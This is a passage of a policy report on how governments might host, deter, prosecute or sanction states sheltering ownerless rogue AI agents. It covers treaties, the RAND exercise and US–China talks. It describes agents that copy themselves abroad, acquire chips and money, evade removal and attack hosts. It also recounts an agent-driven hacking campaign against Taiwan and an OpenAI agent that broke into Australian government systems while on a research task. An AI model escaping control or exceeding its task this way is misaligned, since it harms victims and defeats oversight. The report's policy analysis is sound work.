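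A government without a leading AI company might want the model itself. But it could copy the weights within hours, so it would have much less reason to shelter the agent for years than to let it in for a week.

### What could go wrong for the host?

An agent could harm its host without being hostile to it. If the agent needed more chips or money, local companies and ministries might be the easiest places to take them from. An agent that had worked on government servers might already be inside the defences that keep other hackers out.

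Other states might retaliate against the host. If the host had few chips, it would also commit a large share of them to a site that foreign hackers might damage.

Throwing the agent out could be dangerous too. If it had a copy abroad, it could attack its former host over the internet as easily as before, and it might now have a reason to. A government that feared this might leave the agent alone even if it gained nothing from hosting it.

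### The attack on Taiwan in July 2026

Hackers from outside Taiwan broke into its government's systems in July 2026, using both manual work and AI agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed this on 13 August, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. The day before, the Israeli security company Dream had described the same campaign without naming the victim. Dream said a team of agents worked together for four days, extracting passwords, stealing personnel records and looking for weaknesses in a nuclear safety agency.

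Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) gives further details from the Financial Times. The attackers took over at least 85 government accounts, copied more than 2,500 personnel records and then targeted at least seven energy companies. The ministry said that agents can quickly combine several techniques and use neglected systems, such as backup and testing machines, to reach other systems. It said the affected agencies had dealt with the attack.

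The operators' internal messages were in simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, while Taiwan uses traditional Chinese. Dream's researchers thought the operators probably had a connection to China, but the company did not name a group, and the ministry did not say where the attack came from. The script is weak evidence on its own, because people in other countries use it and an attacker could use it to mislead investigators. Even if the operators were in China, the public evidence does not show that they worked for the government.

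People probably stayed in charge throughout. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warned against exaggerating what the agents could do, because somebody still had to choose whom to attack. That control would suit a government, which could pick a target, collect the stolen data and stop the operation when it wanted. It could do this with software that anyone can download, without hosting an ownerless agent.

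Although Dream recovered the agents' entire working files, a month after the attack neither Dream nor Taiwan's ministry had publicly blamed a government. If a state can get that much deniability from agents it directs, the additional deniability from hosting a rogue AI may not be worth the extra danger.

### A rule for the host's decision

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A government that finds rogue agents on its territory does better to tolerate them when

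*B* + *C* > *aS* + *qL*

Here *B* is the benefit the host gets from the agents' activities, and *C* is the cost of removing them, which it avoids by doing nothing. On the other side, *a* is the chance that other states blame the host, *S* is the penalty they would impose, *q* is the chance that the agents harm the host, and *L* is the loss if they do. Strictly, *q* should count only the added chance of harm from letting the agents stay, because they might also attack from abroad if evicted.

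Suppose a government gets a benefit of 100 units from the agents, and removing them would cost 50. Tolerating them is then worth 150, the benefit plus the avoided cost of removal. With a 30 per cent chance of a penalty of 200 and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 500, the expected losses are 60 + 50 = 110, so the government leaves the agents alone. If *q*, the chance of the 500 loss, is 20 per cent instead, the expected losses rise to 160 and it should remove them. These numbers are only illustrative, but small changes to them show how different governments might decide.

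| Case | Gains | Expected losses | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Starting numbers | 150 | 110 | Tolerate |
| Agents twice as likely to harm the host | 150 | 160 | Remove |
| Agents not yet in the country | 100 | 110 | Don't invite them |
| Host's own hackers would do 80 of the damage anyway | 70 | 110 | Remove |
| Host already so isolated that the penalty is only 50 | 150 | 65 | Tolerate |

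A government that has not let the agents in has no removal work to avoid, so the numbers that justify tolerating agents already there do not justify inviting them in. The fourth case fits states such as North Korea, which already has skilled hackers and so should count only what a rogue AI would add to their work. The last case also fits North Korea, because other countries have few penalties left to threaten it with. Whether it would tolerate such agents depends on which of these effects is larger.

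The least known numbers are *q* and *L*. The others can be estimated from some evidence, since investigators have years of experience attributing attacks, governments publish their sanctions, and ransom payments give a rough idea of the benefit. But no state has a record of living with ownerless agents. The loss, *L*, could be one hacked ministry or a national power failure. If *L* were 1,000 instead of 500, the government in the example could accept at most a 9 per cent chance of harm, and would have no good way to tell 9 per cent from 20.

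If the agents spread while the government waits, they become more dangerous but also harder to remove. Suppose *q* rises to 20 per cent and the removal cost rises from 50 to 80. The expected losses are now 160 and the gains are 180, so the government still tolerates the agents even though they are twice as dangerous. By waiting, a state might lose the ability to remove agents that it could easily have removed at the start.

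The rule treats the government as a single decision-maker, which it may not be. An intelligence service could benefit from the stolen emails while the central bank and the electricity company faced most of the danger. The service would also know the most about the AI agents and have a motive to tell its superiors that the agents were harmless.

### What did American officials do in a rogue AI exercise?

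RAND, an American policy research organisation, has tested how officials might respond to an attack by rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Across the four runs, 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a course of action to the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

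In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

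The players' response depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act forcefully to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading. They saw that they could not prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time.

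Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But uncertainty about further attacks led the players towards more aggressive responses. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

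The players feared that China or another country would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up beforehand so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger.

The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people would want to know first than of what a real government would do. The four groups largely agreed on what they would want to know, but only Americans took part, RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and the players discussed options without having to carry them out.

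### The missing host

In the fictional Robot Insurgency scenario, the agents are everywhere and no government shelters them. The imagined agent in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which copies North Korea's methods, has no host state either. Both scenarios assume that an AI powerful enough to threaten the world would not need a government's help. That may be true, but the scenarios leave out weaker agents that would need a haven.

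The players in RAND's scenario would face a much harder choice if a state were hosting the AI. Suppose they learned that a rogue AI had carried out the attack and that many of its copies were running in China. They would want China's help, but Chinese officials might have known about the copies for months. Accusing China could lose them that help, but if they asked politely, China could promise an investigation and let the copies keep running.

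A hostile state could take advantage of this by blaming its own hackers' attack on a rogue AI and offering to help the victim find it. The RAND players asked for a way to find out who owned an attacking agent and whether the attack was intentional. They would also need to know whether the government of the country where the agent was running had known about it and could have stopped it.

### Can other states deter the host?

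Threats work only on someone who can notice them, weigh the consequences and change course. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that an uncontrolled AI would meet these conditions. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, they argue that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once an AI can copy itself and secure its own compute and energy.

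A rogue AI that plans ahead and wants to keep running may be easier to deter than pessimists think, since it would have a reason to protect its machines. But it would also have to believe that it would be spared if it stopped its attacks, and a government that had promised its voters to destroy every copy could hardly convince it of that.

The host is easier to threaten, because it has territory, trade and officials who want to stay in office. In the starting example, its rivals could change its decision by raising the penalty above about 333 or the chance of blame above 50 per cent. Better attribution would raise the chance of blame without the need for harsher threats. Generous and colleagues point out that nuclear deterrence benefits from satellites that detect launches and laboratories that can trace nuclear material, so an attacker cannot expect to stay hidden. They fear that AI will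 make some weapons much harder to trace and could produce disinformation to hide who used them.

A threat is also less effective if the host expects punishment even after it cooperates. Suppose the host removes the agents, but copies elsewhere continue the attacks and it still faces a 10 per cent chance of blame. Removing the agents lowers that chance from 30 per cent to 10 rather than zero, so the penalty of 200 puts 40 units of pressure on the host instead of 60. To restore the pressure, its rivals would have to raise the penalty to 300 or convincingly promise not to punish a host that cooperates.

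No penalty will make a government remove AI agents it cannot find or reach. If a militia holds the data centre, threatening the government may only weaken the side that would like to help. Other states therefore need to know whether a host is unwilling or unable to act, but an unwilling host would have good reason to pretend to be unable.

### Could they destroy the data centres?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to dominate them or seems likely to escape control. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If these failed, states might bomb the data centre and then threaten the rival's other assets. Hendrycks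 and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary because hacking would be enough.

The threat is somewhat credible because data centres are hard to protect. The paper argues that nothing can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and would make cooling and expansion difficult. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, described earlier, are a wartime precedent.

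Critics of mutual sabotage doubt that governments could see a rival's progress well enough to know when to strike, and worry that the threat itself could lead to war. Both objections are stronger when the target is a rogue AI in a haven. The paper is mainly about giant training projects, which satellites can see. The two servers that run one large copy of a rogue AI could fit in an office's back room, and bombing them would not destroy any copies abroad.

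A strike makes most sense when a large, isolated site supplies most of a rogue AI's new copies and other countries are removing copies faster than they multiply. Even then, the attacker would need to find the site and be confident that the host was not about to close it.

Bombing the most likely hosts would also be dangerous, because Russia, China and North Korea have nuclear weapons. Generous and colleagues say it is unclear where states draw their red lines on AI. They ask how far an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. Hendrycks and colleagues advise putting large data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill many civilians, but a host that wanted to discourage an attack might put its servers near civilians, such as next to a hospital.

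Their paper also suggests a peaceful way to shut down a haven's servers from outside its borders. Manufacturers could update the chips' built-in software to make them check their location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and stop working in a forbidden country. Chips could also need regular permission from the supplier to keep running. But the host could refuse to install the update on chips it already had, and a supplier that disabled the wrong country's chips would lose customers everywhere.

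### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one to AI. Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always stay under human control.

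Rogue agents were among the reasons for the channel. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). RAND's players had asked for something similar a year earlier, although they had a private channel in mind and the governments announced theirs publicly.

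Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on when the governments would use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would catch a rogue AI much earlier but could also produce many more alerts.

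Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. That would help with an agent that escaped from a laboratory. But an ownerless agent on rented servers might have no company to report it, so the host state would hear about it only from a victim or a data centre.

Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He expected a meeting in Shenzhen, around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November, to advance the wider dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, on the eve of the summit, no public statement had explained who would staff the alert channel or what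 would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even a basic channel could affect China's decision about whether to host a rogue AI. Once the United States had sent the address of a data centre and evidence of what was running there, China could no longer claim ignorance and would be more likely to be blamed if it did nothing. But the alert would also reveal how much the United States could see inside China's networks, so intelligence agencies might object to sending it. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

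China has strong reasons of its own to remove a rogue AI, including a large digital economy that the AI could damage. The more isolated states, Russia, Iran and North Korea, are not part of the arrangement. China could pass on a warning to them, but the announcements do not require it to.

### Could a state sell legal status to agents?

Some governments might welcome ownerless agents for the revenue, without wanting to hurt anybody. Panama and Liberia earn fees by registering ships whose owners live elsewhere, and a small state could do the same with AI agents. The Marshall Islands took a step in that direction in 2022 with a law that lets decentralised organisations, some of which run largely on software, register as companies. But the law was for groups of people who use such software, and it did not recognise an AI as a person.

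With legal status, an agent could sign a lease in its own name, open an account at a willing bank and sue a landlord who seized its servers. It would depend less on human front men, who can cheat it or go to prison. It could run outside the country that registered it, so the state could earn fees without supplying any chips.

A registry with 10,000 agents paying $5,000 a year each would bring in $50 million a year. A country that also housed the agents could tax their earnings. If the 3,850 agents on a 10-megawatt site each earned $120,000 a year, the average for North Korea's IT workers abroad, a 10 per cent tax would raise about $46 million a year, at least until competition drove the agents' pay down.

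Other states would not have to recognise the agents' status, and foreign banks could refuse to serve them, so the registering country would have a reason to keep out criminals. It could demand a deposit from each agent, require it to name the data centres it used, and cancel its registration if it broke the law. These conditions would give foreign police initial leads. They would also discourage a state that wanted to attack its rivals deniably, because the registry would record its dealings with the attackers.

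Hyperdimensional argues that a general ban would push self-supporting agents into crime, which is a reason to consider such a registry. An agent that could earn money legally would have less need for a protector such as Russia or North Korea. But the registry would also help agents build up money and compute openly, and a government that depended on their taxes might hesitate to close the accounts of those that later turned to crime.

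## Can treaties and extradition reach an AI agent that has no owner?

A government that traced a rogue AI to a server abroad would normally ask the host state for help before making threats. Two treaties cover such requests in cybercrime cases: the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which has not yet come into force. Diplomats wrote both with human criminals in mind. Neither provides a way to try an ownerless agent, but both require members to grant their police legal powers that could be used to shut one down.

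There is no public record of a court applying either treaty to an ownerless agent, so their reach is open to interpretation.

### How cybercrime law works across borders

Cybercrime treaties require members to criminalise the same acts, including breaking into a computer, intercepting private communications, damaging data and committing fraud by computer. Without common offences, a hacker can escape prosecution because of where he lives. In 2000, investigators traced the ILOVEYOU worm, which had spread around the world by email, to a former student in Manila. Prosecutors dropped the case because the Philippines had no law against releasing such a program.

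Members must also let their police secure electronic evidence before somebody deletes it. Under the UN Convention, authorities can order a company to preserve specified data for up to 90 days, and each state may allow renewals. Police can then demand the data or search the machine. If the machine is abroad, they need mutual legal assistance, which often takes months. Both treaties therefore provide for contact points that answer urgent requests at any hour.

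Extradition, the surrender of a suspect to another country, has more conditions. The alleged conduct must usually be a crime in both countries (dual criminality). Many states refuse to extradite for political offences. The UN Convention also lets a state refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or nationality. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and Germany's generally allows Germans to be sent only to other EU countries and international courts.

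Under both treaties, a state that refuses to extradite someone only because he is its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors if asked. The prosecutors may still decide that the evidence is too weak. Even a hacker convicted abroad may return home early, as two Russians did in the 2024 prisoner exchange.

Extradition rules are written for suspects whom police can arrest and put on a plane. A host state could send a foreign court a copy of an agent's weights, but the original would keep running unless the host also switched it off.

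### Which states have joined?

The Budapest Convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). They include the United States but not Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. Russia helped negotiate the convention but refused to join, objecting that an article on access to data stored in other countries threatened national sovereignty. An October 2025 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that Russia was not really interested in effective cooperation and disliked most members' opposition to state control of information.

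Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In *From Budapest to Hanoi*, Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) expected it to take several years to reach forty ratifications.

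Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Cambodia all signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime on the first day, according to a Dutch government record of the treaty's members (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). None of the five has ratified it, and signing alone does not oblige a state to carry it out. Myanmar was not on the list in October 2026.

The United States has not signed the treaty. In October 2025 the State Department told The Record only that it "continues to review the treaty". The treaty is open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, and states can still join after that. If Russia ratified it and the United States stayed out, neither convention would bind both countries.

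The UN Convention takes its main offences and police powers from the Budapest text. Fidler (2025), in *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, also finds the two similar in substance but thinks their different procedures could matter a great deal. The UN text adds offences such as money laundering, and rules on confiscating criminals' money and equipment. It leaves out the faster methods of obtaining evidence abroad that Budapest members agreed in a 2022 protocol.

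### Could the UN treaty be misused?

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups opposed the UN Cybercrime Convention, warning that governments could use it against dissidents, journalists and independent security researchers, according to the Russian news site Meduza. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that more than 40 countries' governments, including that of the United States, warned during the negotiations that the treaty could become a tool of repression at home and abroad. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* objects that negotiators deliberately left key definitions open.

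The treaty's defenders reply that democratic countries rewrote much of Russia's draft. Members must respect human rights and use their new police powers proportionately. An article in Just Security points out that Russia backed a failed attempt by Iran to remove these safeguards, but it also accepts that Russia may use the treaty against dissidents. The treaty leaves the checks on police largely to each country's own law, and those checks will do little where courts are not independent.

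The dispute also affects a possible rule on rogue AI. Russia, China, Iran and India wanted the treaty to cover more offences, including some kinds of speech, according to another article in Just Security. They can try again in a supplementary protocol, which a UN meeting will discuss in January 2027. A protocol could in principle make it a crime to release a self-supporting AI agent, but governments negotiating one would also have to consider Russia's other proposals. Governments have not even agreed what part outside groups may play in overseeing the main treaty, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026).

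### Testing the articles on an ownerless agent

The preamble to the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (official text reproduced by the Council of the European Union, 2025) includes a promise "to deny safe havens to those who engage in cybercrime". The table compares the convention's main articles with those of the Budapest Convention and applies them to an agent that nobody operates.

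| Subject | UN article | Budapest article | Use against an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and sabotage | 7–10 | 2–5 | None against the agent itself, because a person must act intentionally |
| Making or supplying hacking tools | 11 | 6 | Only against people who meant the agent to commit crimes |
| Computer fraud | 13 | 8 | Doubtful, because somebody must intend a gain for a person |
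| Preserving data | 25 | 16 | Available once police open a criminal investigation |
| Searching and seizing machines and data | 28 | 19 | Available on the same condition |
| Confiscating money and equipment | 31 | None | Uncertain if no person committed an offence |
| Extradition | 37 | 24 | Only for human helpers |
| Mutual legal assistance | 40 | 25 | Available if the host agrees that there is a crime to investigate |

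The main obstacle is intent. Both treaties define illegal access as a crime "when committed intentionally", in the Council of Europe's 2001 wording. The articles on hacking do not mention a person, but the rest of each treaty deals with people and companies. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* notes that AI systems are not legal persons. If an agent's records contained a detailed plan for a break-in, a court could use it as evidence of what happened, but would have no defendant to convict.

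If a person sent the agent to break in, the intent is his, so police should look hard for an operator before they accept that an agent has none. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that reached more than 1.5 million accounts within days. About 17,000 people controlled those accounts, nearly 90 each on average. An operator might falsely claim that his agent acted on its own, which could be hard to disprove if the agent had altered its logs.

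The fraud article has another gap because it requires an intention to obtain money or property "for oneself or for another person". Someone who released an agent that stole money and kept it for its own running costs would not exactly fit either description. Prosecutors could instead charge that person with illegal access or damaging data.

The police powers fit an ownerless agent much better. The UN Convention counts programs as electronic data, so the powers cover an agent's weights, software and memory. Under Article 28, police must be able to seize a machine, copy what is on it and "render inaccessible or remove" the data, which would shut down that copy of the agent. They can also order someone who understands the system, such as a data-centre engineer, to help. A preservation order alone would not stop the agent, because it only obliges the host to keep the data.

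Police can use these powers only in a criminal investigation. Opening one should be easy, because when a victim reports a break-in, nobody knows whether a person was behind it. The treaty provides for confiscation of equipment used in offences and money obtained through them. But if investigators conclude that no person was behind the break-in, a landlord could argue that without an offender there was no offence and ask for his servers back. It would also be unclear whether the agent's stolen cryptocurrency counted as the proceeds of crime.

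A country could solve this within its own borders by letting a court order the removal of a dangerous AI system without proof that anybody had committed a crime. This has a precedent in the prize courts that supervised privateers, which could condemn a captured ship without convicting its captain.

Requests from other states could still fail. A host can refuse mutual legal assistance if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, so a reluctant host could say that no crime had taken place. Both treaties also let a state refuse a request it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. Even a willing host might act too slowly to catch an agent that could copy itself elsewhere within hours.

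### Charging developers, deployers and landlords

An agent without an owner may still have had a careless developer. Neither treaty requires states to make carelessness a crime. The UN Convention requires them to hold companies liable for taking part in offences. The Budapest Convention also covers companies whose poor supervision makes an offence possible, but only if a person working under the company's authority commits the offence for its benefit. A laboratory that let an agent escape by mistake would fall outside both rules.

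The developer would be more likely to face a lawsuit or a regulator's fine, at home or in the country where the damage occurred. If somebody died, some countries might allow a manslaughter charge for gross negligence. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer quoted by Live Science, doubts that a company could escape responsibility by saying its AI had acted alone. But a court's judgment against a company is worth little if the company has no assets in that country, unless courts elsewhere agree to enforce it.

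The person who deploys an agent is more likely to be prosecuted if he knew what it would do. The UN Convention covers anyone who supplies a program designed mainly for hacking and intends it for that use. Both the victim's country and the deployer's own may claim the right to try him. A Russian deployer who stayed in Russia would be at risk only from Russian prosecutors, but he could be arrested on holiday abroad.

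A provider that unknowingly rents servers to an AI agent has probably committed no crime. Once police or a victim send it convincing evidence, it can no longer plead ignorance. If it still accepts payments that it knows came from theft, it might be guilty of money laundering, and the UN text lets courts infer that knowledge from the circumstances. The provider's defence would be that there was legally no theft because there was no offender. It would be simpler to charge the provider with disobeying a court order to switch the server off, but only a court with jurisdiction over the provider could issue one.

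### The break-in at an Australian government portal

Australia faced a much easier case in 2026 than one involving an agent with no owner, because the agent belonged to OpenAI, a company in a friendly country. On 18 June, the agent was researching public spending on health care when it met obstacles on a government website. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and gained access to three other government systems. The Medicare service held combined statistics rather than individual patients' claims, according to Live Science.

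OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, but the treaty covers requests between governments and does not require a company to warn a foreign victim. Logs may be gone by the time a warning arrives, because many companies delete them after a few weeks. Quick cooperation depends on somebody noticing the attack and reporting it.

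The available accounts also give little basis for a hacking charge. The agent's task was research, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told it to break in. The intent problem arises even when an agent has an owner. But the Australian government knew which company to question, and parliament could examine the incident in an inquiry. OpenAI also has customers and a reputation to protect in Australia, while an ownerless agent on a server in Iran would have neither.

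### When is the host state responsible?

States can be responsible for an attack even when no individual can be prosecuted, because the rules for states do not depend on criminal intent. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its officials and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If intelligence officers chose an AI agent's targets, the attack would be their own act, as it would be with any other software, and the state would be responsible for it.

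Protection alone would probably not make the host responsible for the agent's attacks. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, found that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the country responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the evidence did not show that the United States had controlled those operations. By the same standard, a government that supplied an agent with electricity could be at fault for helping it without being responsible for its thefts.

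A state can also break the law by failing to act. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania kept a close watch on the channel and must have known about the mines, yet gave the ships no warning.

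This is the most useful precedent for an ownerless agent, because the victim did not have to identify the culprit. A direct warning, like those the United States and China have agreed to exchange, would establish that the host state knew about the agent. Without one, knowledge would be harder to prove. A court might infer it if the agent occupied a 10-megawatt site connected to the state power company, but probably not if it ran on two servers in an office back room.

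The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by international lawyers invited by a NATO-backed research centre, applies the duty to cyberattacks. In its 2017 edition, the group concluded that a state which knows of a seriously harmful operation on its territory must take all feasible steps to stop it, even when private groups are responsible. Most of the group thought states did not have to monitor their networks for such operations. France and Germany accept that a duty of this kind binds states in cyberspace, but the United States and Britain have said that state practice does not yet establish one.

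The duty is to make an effort, so a state that tries and fails has not broken it. Myanmar's government could claim, perhaps correctly, that it cannot reach a server in a militia's compound, but China could hardly claim that about a data centre in Beijing.

The UN Convention could bring some of these disputes before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). According to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*, members must first negotiate and, if that fails, go to arbitration. If they cannot organise the arbitration within six months, either side can take the case to the ICJ. The article argues that this would make it harder for Russia to keep sheltering cybercriminals, because other members could sue it for refusing to cooperate. Russia could opt out when it ratifies, though it did not under two earlier UN crime treaties.

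All three countries that have ratified the convention have opted out of the ICJ's jurisdiction, which is a discouraging early sign. The October 2025 article in Just Security predicts that the treaty will have little effect on Russian cybercrime, because Russia could already have acted against the gangs without it. A case about an ownerless agent would be even weaker. States have a duty to prosecute citizens they will not extradite, but here there would be no citizen to prosecute, so the victim would have to rely on the vaguer duties to help with investigations. A judgment can also take a long time to have any effect. Albania did not settle its debt to Britain from the Corfu Channel case until the 1990s.

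### Can a victim act without the host's consent?

A victim might want to hack into the host's servers and delete the agent. The UN Convention gives the victim no right to do so, and the Corfu Channel case suggests that a court might object. A few weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. Britain said it needed to secure the evidence. The ICJ held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though it also held Albania responsible for the explosions.

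If a host state has broken its own obligations under international law, the victim state may take countermeasures, which are responses that would otherwise be illegal. They must be proportionate and must not involve force. Deleting the agent remotely might qualify. But the victim could not take countermeasures against a host that had done everything it could, because that host would have broken no obligation.

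The victim could then plead necessity, even if the host had done nothing wrong. It would have to show that the agent posed a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, such as the electricity supply, and that there was no other way to stop it. The victim's response also could not seriously damage an essential interest of the host. Necessity might excuse carefully deleting the agent's files, but not cutting the power to a data centre that also served a hospital.

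Military force needs a stronger justification. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and the United States and some of its allies argue that this extends to attacks by private groups based in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. The United States used this argument in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Mexico, Brazil and other states have questioned it, partly because it lets a powerful country decide for itself that a weaker one has failed.

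Most of what a rogue AI might do, including a theft as large as the one at Bybit, would not count as an armed attack. A deadly attack like the one in RAND's exercise might, but lawyers would still have to decide whether software that nobody directs can carry out an armed attack, since the existing arguments concern groups of people.

If the host is willing but unable to act, the victim can avoid these disputes by getting the host's consent. Myanmar's government could invite Thai police to seize a server in a compound near the border, and under international law the police would need no other justification. But the government might refuse to avoid losing a militia ally.

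## Have sanctions made states surrender people they sheltered?

A state that refuses a legal request to hand over a suspect may still give in to sanctions, restrictions on trade, travel or finance that other governments impose to change its behaviour. Libya surrendered two bombing suspects in 1999 after seven years of UN sanctions, but sanctions did not make Afghanistan's Taliban rulers surrender Osama bin Laden. No government is publicly known to have faced sanctions for hosting a rogue AI, so the evidence comes from cases where states sheltered people and from recent sanctions on Russian hosting companies.

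| Host | Demand | Measures | Time taken | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Surrender two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing | UN bans on flights, arms and some oil equipment; frozen funds | Seven years | Libya handed both men over in April 1999 | Economic pressure and a compromise over the trial |
| Sudan | Extradite three suspects in an attack on Egypt's president; the United States also wanted bin Laden out | UN limits on Sudanese diplomats and officials' travel | About three weeks for bin Laden | Bin Laden left in May 1996; Sudan surrendered none of the three | Sudan wanted better relations and could expel him cheaply |
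| Taliban | Surrender bin Laden | UN flight ban, frozen funds, later an arms embargo | Two years, until the 2001 war | No surrender | An isolated government with little to lose |
| Serbia | Send Slobodan Milošević to the UN war crimes tribunal | Conditions on aid | Nine months after he lost power | Serbia sent him in June 2001 | A new government that needed money |

### Libya and the Lockerbie bombing

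In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. The following year another bomb destroyed a French airliner over Niger, killing 171. In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie bombing. They demanded that Libya surrender both men, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew and pay compensation. With France, they also demanded that Libya give up terrorism.

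The UN Security Council backed these demands in Resolution 731 of January 1992. Libya did not comply, so in March the Council banned arms sales to the country and flights to and from it (Resolution 748). In November 1993 it froze Libyan government funds abroad and banned sales of some oil equipment to Libya (Resolution 883). Hurd (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism*, points out that the Council never stopped Libya from selling oil, which made up 85 per cent of its exports in 1991. Libya supplied about a quarter of Italy's imported oil and also sold oil to Germany, France and Spain.

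Libya's economy suffered anyway. Jentleson and Whytock report in *Who “Won” Libya?* that GDP fell by 30 per cent in 1993 and inflation reached 50 per cent in 1994. They blame low oil prices and mismanagement by Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, as well as the sanctions.

In March 1992 Qaddafi proposed a trial in a neutral country. The United States and Britain insisted on their own courts until August 1998, when they offered a trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. The two men arrived there on 5 April 1999. The Council suspended the sanctions the same day, as soon as the UN Secretary-General reported that the men had arrived, according to the United Nations' *Measures Against Libya Suspended on 5 April* (1999). In January 2001 the court convicted one man and acquitted the other.

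### What persuaded Libya?

By 1998 support for the sanctions was collapsing. That June, the Organisation of African Unity told its members they could ignore the flight ban from September. Hurd argues that the United States and Britain compromised because such defections were damaging the Security Council's authority. Madeleine Albright, then US Secretary of State, wrote in her memoirs that the two governments began to consider other options as their chances of keeping the sanctions faded. The sanctions were therefore putting pressure on the governments that had imposed them as well as on Libya.

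The trial offer best explains why Libya handed the men over in 1999 and not in 1992. Libya also compromised by accepting Scottish judges and Scottish law. In return, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan assured it that Britain and the United States would not use the suspects to undermine the Libyan government or question them about anything unrelated to the trial.

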